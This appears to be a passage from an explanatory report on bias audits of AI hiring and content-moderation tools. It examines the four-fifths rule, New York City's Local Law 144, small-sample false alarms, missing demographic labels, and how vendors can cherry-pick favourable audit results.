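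A different gap remained under the same control. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women 8.3 and 4.4 points more often than identical statements about other groups. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant. In 22 of the 30 templates where the model with the larger gap missed the version about women, it explained that the statement didn't target a group or treated it as personal, although it had described the same sentence about at least one other group as an attack on a protected group.

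Sentences built from the same template may not have the same meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from how people normally use these words. To check this, human readers could judge each of a template's seven versions separately instead of giving them all the same label.

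## Hiring audits: the four-fifths rule, small categories and New York City's law

Audits of hiring software usually compare selection rates, so they avoid the disputed labels that complicate the chest X-ray studies. The auditor only needs to know who applied, which group they belong to and who advanced. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

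### The 1978 guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work. The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which three other federal agencies also adopted. Under section 4D, as presented by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still use a procedure with adverse impact after validating it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance.

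A difference in selection rates may count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if the difference is statistically and practically significant. A difference that puts the ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. Section 4D does not specify a minimum group size or a significance test.

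The guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices that exclude one group more than another, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposed rescission that had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the guidelines apparently remain formally in place,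 though federal agencies are unlikely to enforce them.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent audit of automated hiring and promotion tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old, and the auditor must report at least:

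1. the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two;
2. the impact ratio for each of these categories;
3. the number of people left out because their sex or race is unknown.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can miss a difference among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same median, but one group's standard deviation is 20% smaller. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people above a cut-off that 10% of the group with the wider spread reach, about 5.5% of the other group reach it, so the ratio of their interview rates is 0.55.

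The rule requires no confidence interval, significance test or repeated run, and it sets no pass mark. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on audit results, although other discrimination laws still apply. DCWP checks only that employers have an audit and give the required notices. It refers discrimination claims to the city's human rights commission.

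Under the rule's section on data, auditors must normally use data on real applicants, but they may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined what counts as statistically significant and leaves the decision to the auditor. The phrase presumably means that there should be enough data for a reliable result. Taken literally, it would make little sense, because even a very large audit of a fair tool would usually find no significant difference.

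Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. The drawback is that the 2% threshold ignores how many people are in the category. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900, which is large enough for a precise estimate. In one of the examples in Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit*, the auditor must include a category of four people because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants.

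In that example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men did too, so both categories had the highest scoring rate, 75%. If the fourth Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander man had swapped places with a white man just above the median, the rate for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men would have been 100%. The ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, and the ratios for all 13 other categories would have been below 0.8.

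### One more selection, and a ratio of 0.95

The city's other example covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combined categories. White men have the highest selection rate. The table adds approximate 95% intervals, which the city does not require. They use the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm,

√( (1−p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1−p₂)/(n₂p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes.

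| Category | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | reference |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |
| Native American women, with one more selected | 8 of 17 | 47.1% | 0.90 | 0.54 to 1.51 |

One more selection would move Native American women from below the four-fifths limit to well above it, and their interval is so wide that we can't conclude much about the tool from either ratio. Black men pass at 0.81, but their interval excludes 1, so the evidence that their selection rate differs from white men's is stronger than the evidence for Native American women, who fail. That evidence is still modest, because the difference would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing 13 categories against white men.

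In a very large pool, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule easily despite a real difference. Suppose it screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 47.5% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. The gap of 2.5 points is about 3.5 standard errors, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 0.98, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 250 more women. Under the federal guidelines, this could count as adverse impact only if the difference also matters in practice, and a significance test can't establish that.

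### How often a fair process falls below 0.8

The table shows how often a group's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance if a tool selected everyone with equal probability and the comparison group were so large that its selection rate hardly varied.

| People in the group | Selection rate 50% | Selection rate 20% | Selection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 38% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 41% | 36% |
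| 50 | 6% | 19% | 28% |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 26% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 6% | 21% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 1% | 13% |

The selection rate matters as much as the size of the group, because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many people the tool selects. At a rate of 5%, a group of 500 has only about 25 selections, and a fair tool would fall below 0.8 about one time in eight. The percentages don't fall smoothly because selections are whole numbers. At a rate of 20%, a group of 10 falls below the limit with one selection or none, and a group of 20 with three or fewer.

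Audits of many categories produce far more false alarms, partly because each category is compared with whichever one happened to do best. If every applicant in the city's example had the same 47.5% chance of selection, at least one of the 14 categories would have a ratio below 0.8 in about 97% of pools. Leaving out the three categories under 2% would lower that share to about two-thirds of pools. A single ratio below 0.8 in a table like the city's is therefore almost no evidence against a tool.

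### Missing demographic data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The city's example leaves out 250 people for this reason, and auditors aren't allowed to guess the missing information. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined how missing demographic data affects a different kind of audit, one that recommends a training method. The study used US census survey data, not hiring records, to predict people's income, employment, public health coverage and whether they had moved house.

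Each audit compared ordinary training with four methods for reducing group differences and recommended the one that did best on a chosen fairness criterion. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods, but used all the labels to evaluate the methods. A "flip" meant that the audit recommended a different method than it had with complete labels, not that a pass became a fail or that the order of the groups changed.

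By this definition, 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons flipped with logistic regression, and 41.1% flipped when Tomar repeated the study with a random forest. When Tomar repeated the logistic regression audits with complete labels and another seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than repeating the whole audit did. The new seed also selected different people from the survey, so the 53.8% is not a pure seed effect. It also can't serve as a baseline for the random forest, which may vary more between runs.

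Many of the changes in recommendation were also trivial. With no labels, 60.2% of recommendations changed, but three of the five methods then produced identical models, and the audit chose among them alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%. Across all levels of missing data, only 18.1% of comparisons had both a changed recommendation and a lead of at least 1 point for the recommended method in each audit.

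In one of Tomar's baselines, which compared pairs of complete-label runs with ordinary training, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs 58.4% of the time. Each audit covered about 12 combinations, each with at least 25 people in the test set. An auditor who identifies the worst-served category from one run could therefore easily identify a different one from the next.

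### Small score changes and changed shortlists

Applicant-tracking software often ranks people by how well their résumés match a job description. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ranking in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of them work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, but they used an artificial example rather than a system in use. Language models wrote résumés without personal details for 100 candidates, then nine more versions of each that added details such as sex, age, commuting distance or a disability. The software ranked the candidates for five jobs.

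Average scores rose by only 0.0013 to 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the version, but candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places among the 100. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of them moved into or out of the top ten. Since each job's shortlist has only ten places, 8% to 16% of those places went to someone else.

Yashwant and colleagues conclude that stable scores do not guarantee stable ranks. This is right in principle, because when many candidates have nearly equal scores, a small change in score can move a candidate several places. But the figures exaggerate the contrast, because rises and falls cancel out in the average score change but not in the average rank change, which uses absolute values. The study also doesn't measure how much ranks change from rewording alone. A language model wrote every version, and a rewrite with no personal details might also have moved candidates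 several places.

All nine impact ratios lay between 0.84 and 0.92, above the limit of 0.8, but the study defined them unusually, as the share of the original shortlist that remained. The ordinary ratio would have been exactly 1, because the software ranked each version of the résumés separately and always selected ten out of 100. The five jobs had 50 shortlist places in total, so three more changes would have taken the lowest ratio below 0.8. Separate ranking also hides some kinds of bias. If the software took 0.1 off every woman's score, the order among the women would stay the same, and the penalty would show only in the average score.

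The study used one run with one seed. Yashwant and colleagues warn that its borderline results may not recur, and say repeated trials are necessary before anyone relies on such results, including in legal disputes.

### A fixed threshold or an interval

A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and anyone who can divide two percentages can check the result. Different employers' audits also use the same calculation. The auditor has fewer choices to make than with an interval, which requires a confidence level and a method. In simulated audits by Ceross and Zhu, changing only the method greatly increased the number of firm conclusions, including wrong ones.

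An interval can also make the test too easy to pass. If a tool failed only when its whole interval lay below 0.8, an employer with 17 applicants in a category would pass almost regardless of the result. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 0.8 would instead fail many fair tools. At a selection rate of 50%, a fair tool would need about 315 people in each group to pass four times out of five, and at 5% it would need about 6,000.

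These arguments count against using the interval to decide the verdict, but employers could still publish it. The city already requires them to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each category, so adding an interval would take almost no extra work. Readers could then see that a ratio of 0.79 is much less certain for 17 people than for 5,000. The federal guidelines already distinguish such cases, and New York's rule could do the same while keeping the simple ratio.

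Repeated runs are useful in fewer cases. If a tool has already screened real applicants, the decisions being audited are fixed, and the remaining uncertainty comes from who applied. Repetition matters when the tool gives varying answers to the same résumé, when the auditor uses artificial test data, or when the vendor often retrains the model. The city's rule requires a yearly audit but does not mention retraining, so one audit may cover several versions of a model with different gaps between groups.

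### Choosing a favourable result

Repeated runs can make an audit less reliable if the vendor chooses which one to publish. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.75 and measured ratios vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, as they would with about 600 people per group and selection rates of 50% and 37.5%. A single audit would give a ratio above 0.8 about 16% of the time. With ten independent test samples, the best result would exceed 0.8 about 82% of the time. With ten overlapping splits of one dataset, that chance would be lower, but still higher than with a single split. A vendor could also choose the number format. In Zhang and Chu's employment test, reduced precision alone turned a failed audit into a pass.

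Training several models and using the fairest one is different, because applicants then face the fairer model. It becomes misleading if the vendor audits one model and sells another, or if it reports the test result that guided the choice, which will usually make the model look fairer than it is.

New York's requirement to use real applicants' data limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. DCWP lets employers restrict the data to a region or period if the audit explains why, and it sets no standards for test data. Vendors may arrange audits of their own tools and coordinate data collection, and employers may pool their data. Suppose a tool selects 50% of 200 men and 35% of 200 women at one employer, and 50% of 800 men and 50% of 800 women at another. The first employer's ratio is 0.70, but the pooled ratio is 0.94. The first employer may rely on the pooled audit because it contributed its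 own data.

Yashwant and colleagues call a related practice "threshold-shopping", in which an auditor adjusts the limits until the results look acceptable. They recommend fixing the thresholds before calculating anything and tracing every result to one locked configuration and seed. This prevents a vendor from changing the rules afterwards, but the one permitted seed could still be unusually favourable. The safeguard would be stronger if the independent auditor chose the data and several seeds in advance and published every result. In the example with ten test samples, readers would then see one or two passes among ten results that average about 0.75.
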